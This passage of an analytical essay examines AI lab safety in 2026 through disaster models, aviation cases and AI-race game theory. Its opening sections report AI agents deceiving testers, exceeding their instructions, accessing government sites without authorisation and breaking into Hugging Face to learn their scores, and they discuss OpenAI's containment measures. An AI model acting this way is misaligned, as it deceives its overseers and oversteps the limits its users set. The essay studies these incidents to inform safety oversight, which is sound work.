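OpenAI continued to release models, launching GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In the same week as the Sol and Luna launch, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had just disclosed more cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including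 by accessing government websites without authorisation.

These cases might mean that the August measures had not worked, or only that better monitoring had caught more. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know when each case happened and how the company found it.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back.

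OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that the incident-response loop can affect a release. The company gave up a launch planned for the following month because of test results, before any customer was harmed. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Under this arrangement, how much a poor test result affects a release depends on how a few managers weigh it against a lost launch.

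The decision also suggests that one cause of the July incident remained. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone beyond their task to learn about their scores, and two months later a new model was more likely than earlier models to exceed its task. OpenAI can't simply remove persistence in training, because customers want agents that work for hours without help, so it has to teach the model which obstacles to overcome and which to respect.

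OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. In early September, Sam Altman, its chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with staff after warnings from former researchers and several resignations. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the company had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A pause in training could free some of that capacity for customers, so OpenAI would give up less than usual by being cautious. This would not explain why it cancelled a finished model.

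On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also proposed a change in how it decides whether to continue training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on those who urged caution. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

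OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and about ten weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The dates are consistent with this, since GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, but the ten-week gap is within the range of the gaps between OpenAI's GPT-5 releases in 2025.

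The November document describes separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This does not include the time needed to notice a problem, which may be much longer if each of an agent's actions looks harmless on its own.

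Most of these measures limit what a misbehaving model can do. Labs still need them because researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that a model will stay within its instructions, and a lab that waited for a complete solution would have no protection in the meantime. Containment becomes a symptomatic remedy in Marais and Leveson's sense if its success reduces the effort to make models trustworthy. The alignment tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra are a sign that this has not happened at OpenAI so far.

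The seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have found out why the earlier model deceived its testers and changed its training accordingly, or it may have adjusted the model just enough to pass. Running both models on the same alignment tests, including some that OpenAI had not used during training, would help show which it did.

The break-in happened less than five months ago, and Haunschild and colleagues would expect attention to safety to be high this soon afterward. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, which gives managers another reason to remember it. But the monitoring uses computing power every day, even when it finds nothing. After a year or two without a serious incident, someone at OpenAI will probably ask whether the company still needs all of the monitoring.

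## How a lack of accidents weakens safeguards

People who propose cutting monitoring after two years without an accident may remember the last one well but see the quiet period as evidence that the danger has passed.

Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, study how a lack of accidents weakens safeguards, using the simulation of high-risk installations from the background section. It has an *operator*, such as an airline, and a *regulator* that oversees it. In their account, regulators can't do their job without relying on operators, and the two come to cooperate too closely because nothing seems to be going wrong. They reject the common explanation that disasters happen because the industry has captured its regulator, which then serves the industry's interests.

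### The five loops

- *Learning from common failures:* Engineers learn from each breakdown of new equipment, so breakdowns become rare and learning slows.
- *Cooperation between regulator and operator:* As failures become rare, perceived risk falls and the regulator trusts the operator more. It lets the operator relax measures that would keep a dangerous event from becoming a disaster.
- *Drift:* The operator trades safety for productivity until a disaster or a public warning prompts a review.
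- *Freezing of standards:* Failures prompt the industry to update its safety standards. With fewer failures the updates slow down, while new components and new uses make the old standards less relevant.
- *Whistleblowing:* Once practice has become unsafe enough, an insider goes public. This has the same kinds of effects as a disaster, but it can happen sooner.

Most quantities in the model range from 0 to 1. With the constants listed in *Model documentation*, the cooperation loop comes down to four equations:

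change in perceived risk per month = (common failures per month − perceived risk) ÷ 24

change in trust per month = (1 − perceived risk − trust) ÷ 12

cooperation = normal cooperation × trust ÷ 0.8

change in prevention capacity per month = (1 − cooperation − prevention capacity) ÷ 24

The gap between perceived risk and the failure rate shrinks by about 4% each month, so perceived risk takes years to catch up. The normal level of cooperation is 0.5. Prevention capacity stops a dangerous event from becoming a disaster.

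Three more relations determine when the buffer is too small:

safety gap = 1 − (safety of the operator's practices × safety of industry standards)

change in likelihood of disaster per month = (safety gap − likelihood of disaster) ÷ 24

a disaster happens when likelihood of disaster > prevention capacity

The likelihood here is an index, not a probability, and a disaster always happens as soon as the index exceeds the capacity.

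### How learning sets up a disaster

Until someone blows the whistle or a disaster happens, perceived risk depends only on common failures. The disaster itself depends on the operator's practices and the industry's standards, which can deteriorate while common failures become rarer. Solving the equations with the documented constants gives approximately these values for the first four years:

| Month | Common failures per month | Perceived risk | Trust | Prevention capacity | Likelihood of disaster |
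|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 36 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The engineers have cut the equipment's common failures by about 70%, but the regulator mistakenly treats this as evidence about a different kind of failure.

Fewer failures also slow the updating of standards. In the model, the number of months an update takes is 12 divided by the number of common failures per month. The update time starts at about 44 months and reaches 150 months by month 48, which is longer than the ten years the simulation covers.

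Near month 52, the safety gap passes 0.72, the level at which an insider goes public. The warning raises perceived risk and starts a review of industry practices, but the review is too weak to prevent a disaster. Near month 64, the likelihood of disaster exceeds prevention capacity and a disaster happens. Perceived risk then jumps, and both the operator and the industry become much safer. The push to re-examine practices dies out about 30 months after its peak, and by the end of the ten years safety is starting to erode again.

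Some of the change in the table comes from the starting values. Likelihood starts at zero even though the safety gap is already 0.51 in month 0, so it would rise for a while even if nobody relaxed any safeguards. Perceived risk also starts far above the failure rate. The disaster would still happen if likelihood started higher, only sooner.

### Which changes prevent the disaster

*Model documentation* reports what happens when the constants change:

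| Change | Result within ten years |
|---|---|
| Each of the 12 most influential constants, raised or lowered by 10%, one at a time | A disaster in all 24 runs |
| Initial safety raised from 0.7 to a perfect 1.0 | A later disaster |
| Normal cooperation cut from 0.5 to 0.3 | No disaster |
| Whistleblowing threshold lowered from 0.72 to 0.56 | No disaster, but six episodes of whistleblowing |
| Effect of technical safety knowledge on industry standards doubled | No disaster, but only just |
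| Normal cooperation of 0.2, a whistleblowing threshold of 0.65 and a 50% larger effect on standards | No disaster, and one episode of whistleblowing near the end |

Starting with perfect safety only delays the weakening of safeguards, because the operator still drifts and the standards still become outdated. Less cooperation helps by keeping the buffer larger. When trust is 0.70, prevention capacity moves towards 0.56 if normal cooperation is 0.5, and towards 0.74 if it is 0.3.

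Insiders go public earlier when the whistleblowing threshold is 0.56. The safety gap starts at 0.51, so the first warning comes within about six months. Each warning improves the operator's practices only slightly, which is why it takes six in the model. However, the regulator's trust stays fairly high and prevention capacity keeps shrinking.

Doubling the effect of safety knowledge does not solve the problem. At the end of the tenth year, capacity is 0.45 and likelihood is 0.43, so a run of 11 or 12 years might well have ended in disaster.

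The 10% tests change one constant at a time, and the successful changes were larger than that, with a 40% cut in normal cooperation and a 22% cut in the whistleblowing threshold. The tests therefore don't show that the disaster is nearly inevitable.

The equations also make low cooperation look safer than it is, because cooperation's only effect in them is to reduce prevention capacity. Real regulators need operators' data and expertise, and may miss more problems if operators refuse to talk to them. Bhardwaj and Akkermans write about keeping cooperation in a "Goldilocks range", but their equations can show only the upper limit of that range. Whistleblowers in the model are also never wrong, although an earlier conference abstract on the research, *The anatomy of man-made disasters* (2023), recommends protecting organisations from false claims as well as protecting whistleblowers.

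Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose constants that made the model behave like a real case, the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, rather than estimating them from data. The base run's resemblance to that crash is therefore not evidence for the model, and the 12 months between the warning and the disaster are not a forecast for any other industry.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft tilts the horizontal part of its tail by turning a long screw inside a nut, and the nut's threads had worn away. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *Safety Recommendation* (2003) attributes the wear to insufficient lubrication. It lists the airline's longer intervals between lubrications and between checks for wear as contributing factors, along with the Federal Aviation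 Administration's (FAA's) approval of both.

The intervals grew over more than a decade. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, gives these figures, in flight hours:

| Year | Between lubrications | Between checks for wear |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
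| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Guzzetti led the NTSB group that examined the tail mechanism. His *From C-Check to Tragedy* puts the original lubrication interval at 500 hours but gives the same final figures.

The wear check came from the kind of learning in the model's first loop. After a year of flying the DC-9, the MD-80 series' predecessor, airlines reported faster wear than the manufacturer had predicted, and the manufacturer introduced the check. Later, safe flights became a reason to check less often. Dekker explains that an airline sees at once how much time and money a longer interval saves, but can't easily measure how much safety it has given up. If the next flights land safely, the decision looks correct. Each new interval was only a step beyond the last approved one, much as in the normalization of deviance at NASA.

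The FAA's role resembles the cooperation loop. Guzzetti reports that the airline extended its lubrication interval four times between 1987 and 1996, with the FAA's permission and no supporting data. For the last extension, according to an FAA inspector, the airline's only justification was that the manufacturer had recently lengthened its own recommended interval. No one required mechanics to record the wear they measured, so neither the airline nor the regulator could see how fast the nuts were wearing out.

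The aviation industry had some warnings. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* lists earlier problems with similar screw-and-nut mechanisms, including a DC-8 nut that lost all its threads in 1997. The DC-8 had two of these screws and the MD-83 only one, so the same failure was much more dangerous on the newer design. An airline that counted only crashes of its own type of aircraft would have missed these warnings.

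### The mechanic who warned

Alaska Airlines also had a whistleblower, John Liotine, a lead mechanic in Oakland. In 1997 he recommended replacing the mechanism on the aircraft that later crashed, because a test found its wear at the limit of 0.040 inches. Other mechanics repeated the test, measured 0.033 inches and returned the aircraft to service. The Seattle Times' *No criminal charges against Alaska; airline settles with whistle-blower* (2001) reports that the airline faced no criminal charges and settled with Liotine.

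In October 1998, Liotine told the FAA that supervisors were signing off on maintenance that nobody had done or that they had no authority to approve. Federal agents seized Alaska Airlines' records that December. In August 1999, the airline put Liotine on paid leave, saying he had become disruptive, and he was still on leave when the aircraft crashed five months later.

His report to the FAA came 15 months before the crash, close to the 12 months in the model. But the FAA's case concerned two other aircraft, which the airline had flown more than 840 times without assurance that their maintenance was complete. Acting on it might not have led anyone to the worn nut.

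The FAA revoked two supervisors' licences and suspended a third's. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Alaska Airlines. Liotine sued the airline for libel after it called his recommendation to replace the part "incorrect". The airline reportedly paid about $500,000 to settle, without admitting anything.

Inspections after the crash give better evidence that Alaska had a wider problem. According to The Seattle Times' *Did Alaska Airlines' 'can-do' ethic go too far?* (2000), 6 of Alaska's 34 MD-80s (17.6%) failed an emergency check for worn mechanisms. At 20 other airlines, 16 of 1,073 (1.5%) failed. All of these airlines flew the same type of aircraft, so its design can't explain why Alaska's failure rate was about 12 times as high. In March 2000, after the crash, 64 of Alaska's mechanics complained in a letter to its chief executive that they had faced pressure and threats.

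Alaska's response fits the recovery phase of the model. It hired 130 mechanics and created a post for a head of safety who reported directly to the chief executive. The NTSB recommended that the FAA approve a longer maintenance interval only after the airline presented data showing that it would create no hazard, so a clean record would not be enough. It also recommended that intervals allow for a mechanic missing a task or doing it badly.

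### Boeing and the FAA

The 737 MAX shows how a regulator's trust can weaken oversight at a much larger company. Barkett and colleagues argue that trust built over decades of mostly successful collaboration replaced independent checks when Boeing employees did much of the aircraft's certification work. Unlike the regulator in the model, some FAA engineers saw a problem. The congressional investigation into the two crashes found that they had raised concerns about certification and that their managers had overruled them.

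After the crashes, the FAA trusted Boeing less. According to AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*, the agency stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory. The fault behind the two crashes was in the aircraft's design, which is approved separately.

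In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that Boeing had not properly documented work on the panel, so no quality inspector checked that workers had closed it correctly. The FAA had already taken back the final check, issuing the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft itself, but the mistake happened earlier in production. In the model, less cooperation always adds to prevention capacity, but in practice the effect also depends on which stages of production the regulator checks.

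The FAA then returned this authority to Boeing in two steps. From September 2025, the two issued airworthiness certificates on alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free inspectors to watch production more closely (*Boeing Airworthiness Certificates*, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, citing its confidence in the company and eight months of data showing consistent production quality.

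The model would predict growing trust in the operator after a period of good results. However, the FAA had measured production quality, which is better evidence than a lack of crashes. Moving inspectors from the final check to the factory floor may also help catch mistakes like the one behind the blowout. The test will be whether the FAA keeps them there after several good years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the agency's promise to continue its "aggressive oversight" until Boeing had fixed its production problems.

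### How well the model fits AI

The confidence trap develops only in a period with few incidents, and AI labs have not had one. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's antisemitic messages and the Hugging Face break-in all happened within 15 months. Each new model can also fail in new ways, so engineers never learn as much about it as they do about an aircraft that stays in service for decades.

In the model, frequent failures keep the regulator alert. If common failures stayed at 0.6 a month, perceived risk would settle at 0.6, trust at 0.4 and prevention capacity at 0.75. But frequent failures also lower productivity, and the operator then cuts safety faster to make up for it. Frequent incidents may therefore keep outsiders worried while increasing the pressure inside a lab.

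The trap could still apply to catastrophic failures, which have not happened yet. If a lab corrects a flattering chatbot within days, its managers may come to believe they could correct any other problem as quickly. Barkett and colleagues add that each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model.

Oversight of AI labs differs more from the model. The FAA had inspectors and legal powers and chose to hand some of its work to Boeing, but no agency ever did the evaluations that AI labs now do themselves. The simulation starts with prevention capacity at its maximum and follows its decline, but much of that capacity does not yet exist for AI. Cutting cooperation between labs and regulators would achieve little until someone else could do the testing.

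Barkett and colleagues propose outside evaluators that labs don't fund and can't shut out, and separate evidence of safety for every new generation of models. Requiring separate evidence targets the confidence trap, since a lab could no longer use its record with old models as proof that a new one is safe. Outside evaluation would take longer to set up, because most of the people who know how to evaluate the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

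A version of the cooperation loop could also operate inside a lab, with managers acting as the regulator and product teams as the operator. After several launches without trouble, managers might let a product team skip part of a safety review. Checking whether this was happening would require the lab's own records, though OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against it at that lab.

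### Are resignations a warning?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI. At Anthropic he worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the labs, though he did not claim it was fake. He thought researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

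Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

Within a month, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and told NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The News International summarised his view as a call for the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, but this does not answer his complaint about the pace of launches.

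Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argued that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable. If he is right, OpenAI won't fall into the confidence trap, because it won't have a long quiet period in which to become complacent. Instead, it will keep learning from failures until one is too large to recover from.

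In the model, an insider speaks out only when safety has fallen below a certain level, so a warning is reliable evidence of decline. The two resignations are weaker evidence. Coxon's objection to private companies racing towards superintelligence would apply even to a lab whose safeguards were improving. Robinson had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, so he was better placed to notice a change, but his public argument was about OpenAI's culture and incidents that were already known. Liotine, by contrast, had given the FAA specific claims about maintenance records, which investigators could check.

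Both men also spoke after the Hugging Face break-in had made the danger more visible. They may have been warning of something worse to come, as the insider in the model does, or reacting to the same news as everyone else.

Resignations and warnings from former researchers may have had some effect, since several came before Sam Altman's talk of a voluntary pause. But resigning also harms the lab's safety, because safety employees who leave take their knowledge with them and can no longer report what happens there.

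Labs can also make people less willing to speak up. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. The dismissals may have been justified, but if colleagues concluded that raising concerns was risky, they would wait longer before going public. In the simulation, going public sooner prevented the disaster.

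Labs could make departures easier to interpret by publishing the percentage of safety staff and of other technical staff who leave each year. If 10% of both groups left, the safety departures would probably reflect an ordinary job market. If 30% of safety staff left and only 10% of the others, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the safety staff had seen a problem.

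## How rival labs change one another's choices

If Coxon is right that fear of a faster competitor keeps researchers working, each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory studies such choices, often by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice, though every player may dislike the outcome.

### A race with one decision each

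*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

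A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which also ranges from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − D. The second team's payoff would then be about s − D, compared with s × (1 − enmity) if it lets the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader can afford at most

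s = D ÷ enmity

A leader with a margin of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. A close race is therefore dangerous even if the leader wants to be careful.

Solving the model with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
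| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 61% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Information also makes it more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, so it is less tempted to cut. When teams mind less about a rival winning, knowing only their own capability can be more dangerous than knowing everyone's, but knowing neither is still safest.

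### How unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models developers as copying others who are doing well rather than calculating carefully, so a strategy spreads if it does better than the alternative. Unsafe developers finish the race s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything.

If the prize is large and close, it outweighs all other income. Counting the prize per unit of time, so that finishing sooner is worth more, gives these payoffs:

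| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s ÷ 2 |

Suppose unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, but has a probability p of causing a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But in a population split evenly between the two types, safe developers do better only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if nobody did it. When p is above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation.

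Below 33%, the developers themselves gain from taking the risk. The model includes only their payoffs, so it does not show that the public would gain too. When the prize is far off, Han and colleagues found conditions under which encouraging more risk-taking would improve the overall result.

### The race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a similar race. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 finished. Each volunteer represented a company and competed against one other volunteer. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's previous choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of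 being the last.

In each round, players earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the points. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

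A player who made the same choice in every round could expect these totals:

| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always unsafe can expect 6.8 points each instead of 59. From the second round on, the 90% group still chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, the same as the 60% group. The experimenters had predicted before collecting data that the two groups would differ. They later added a 10% group, which chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The risk people accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

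The rival's previous move was a better predictor. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A participant with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after the rival played safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival played unsafe. However, the experimenters had not planned this analysis. Their planned statistical model allowed for some pairs being generally less safe than others. In that model, when the participant had just played safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

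The experiment gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless, which is the effect in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing unsafe by about a third, from a 50% chance to 57%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to play unsafe again.

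The experiment shows that a rivalry loop can arise even among strangers competing for £2, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in a company. The setback also hit only the winner, so players who fell behind avoided it, whereas a disaster that harms everyone would also harm a lab that had fallen behind.

There is some direct evidence that companies respond quickly to news about rivals. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). This shows that rumours can redirect a lab's research, but not that OpenAI cut safety work to make room for the effort.

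### When two labs can slow down together

A lab that can watch its rival and change speed at any time can slow down on the condition that the rival does too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can do this. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only if at least one firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. It can then happen at any time, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

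A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases at top speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, is the same everywhere beyond the safe level, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

| Hazard | Possible equilibria | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
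| Between the thresholds | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 1 |

The lower threshold is the profit growth that each firm gives up if both slow down. The upper threshold is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. Between the two thresholds, both firms would rather they both slowed down, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. They can sustain the slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. Faster safety research reduces the danger directly and also makes it easier for firms to slow down, because it lowers both thresholds.

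Many people in the industry say they want to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing capability research so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Firms between the two thresholds would want a joint slowdown. But critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits, which would give those firms another reason to ask for it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an objection from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An agreement between two American labs would be worth less to them if a third developer kept racing.

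Pacing also requires each firm to notice when the other speeds up. AI labs use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may find out late. Suppose capability becomes visible only after a fixed lag. In the example, the hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate (how quickly firms lose interest in later profits) is 3. With these values, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.6 units of time. In one unit, a racing firm's profit would grow about sevenfold if its rival stood still. If the hazard is 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.2. If the lag exceeds the limit, a firm that cheats can build such a lead that its rival's eventual response no longer deters it.

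Fudenberg and Koh recommend transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single decision, so a team that learns a rival is close can use that information only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race unfolds over time, and a firm has a reason not to speed up if it knows its rivals would notice and respond. A lab that publishes its models' capabilities without giving others a way to detect and respond to a sudden acceleration would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

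More transparency doesn't always help rival firms stop racing, according to a paper quoted in Import AI (2026). If each firm only moderately trusts the other to be rational, faster detection can tempt it to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. As detection improves further, stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

### The number of labs and the size of the prize

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety, and the probability of disaster rises. They also find that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects human-level AI to leave it worse off.

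A firm can rationally stay in a dangerous race because leaving does not protect it from a disaster that another firm causes. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 100 and a disaster at −200. If it leaves, its rival causes a disaster with probability 50%, so the firm's expected value is −100. If it stays, the risk rises to 55%, but the firm has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 200 = −87.5. The firm is better off staying, although it would prefer that nobody built the technology.

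Giving firms more resources always speeds up development, but it lowers risk only when the number of firms is below a critical level, and raises risk above that level. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining firms so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Limiting every lab's computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with few labs.

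*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates two reasons why labs race. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Second, a lab's speed endangers everyone, but the lab counts only its own share of the harm. In the paper's model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research and always use 5% for safety.

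| Reasons for racing that remain | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Only the uncounted harm | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the other reason, which is that labs count only a third of the harm. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing it second lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of that reduction. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other, so a lab that counts only a third of the harm responds three times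 as strongly to the prize.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's starting assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend 50% on capability research. The model therefore can't confirm that real labs move fast because of a contest. It shows that, under these assumptions, impatience and uncounted harm are too weak to explain a race this fast. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for only 44% on average, and the uncounted harm matters more.

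In the same model, two labs would spend 11% on capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four labs would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would rise to 81%. If each additional lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total danger still rose in every case Gan calculated.

One lab's restraint has a limited effect. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment to caution can slow competitors. Neither result supports the fear that rivals will always use one lab's pause to speed up, although Gan shows that they can speed up if the prize is small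 compared with what labs would keep anyway.

Gan's model also produces policy resistance, meaning that labs' reactions offset part of a policy's benefit. In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the probability at 66%.

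In this model, publishing all capability research immediately would end the race, because no lab could get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep some findings secret. Publication could also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

### Warnings that rivals distrust or exploit

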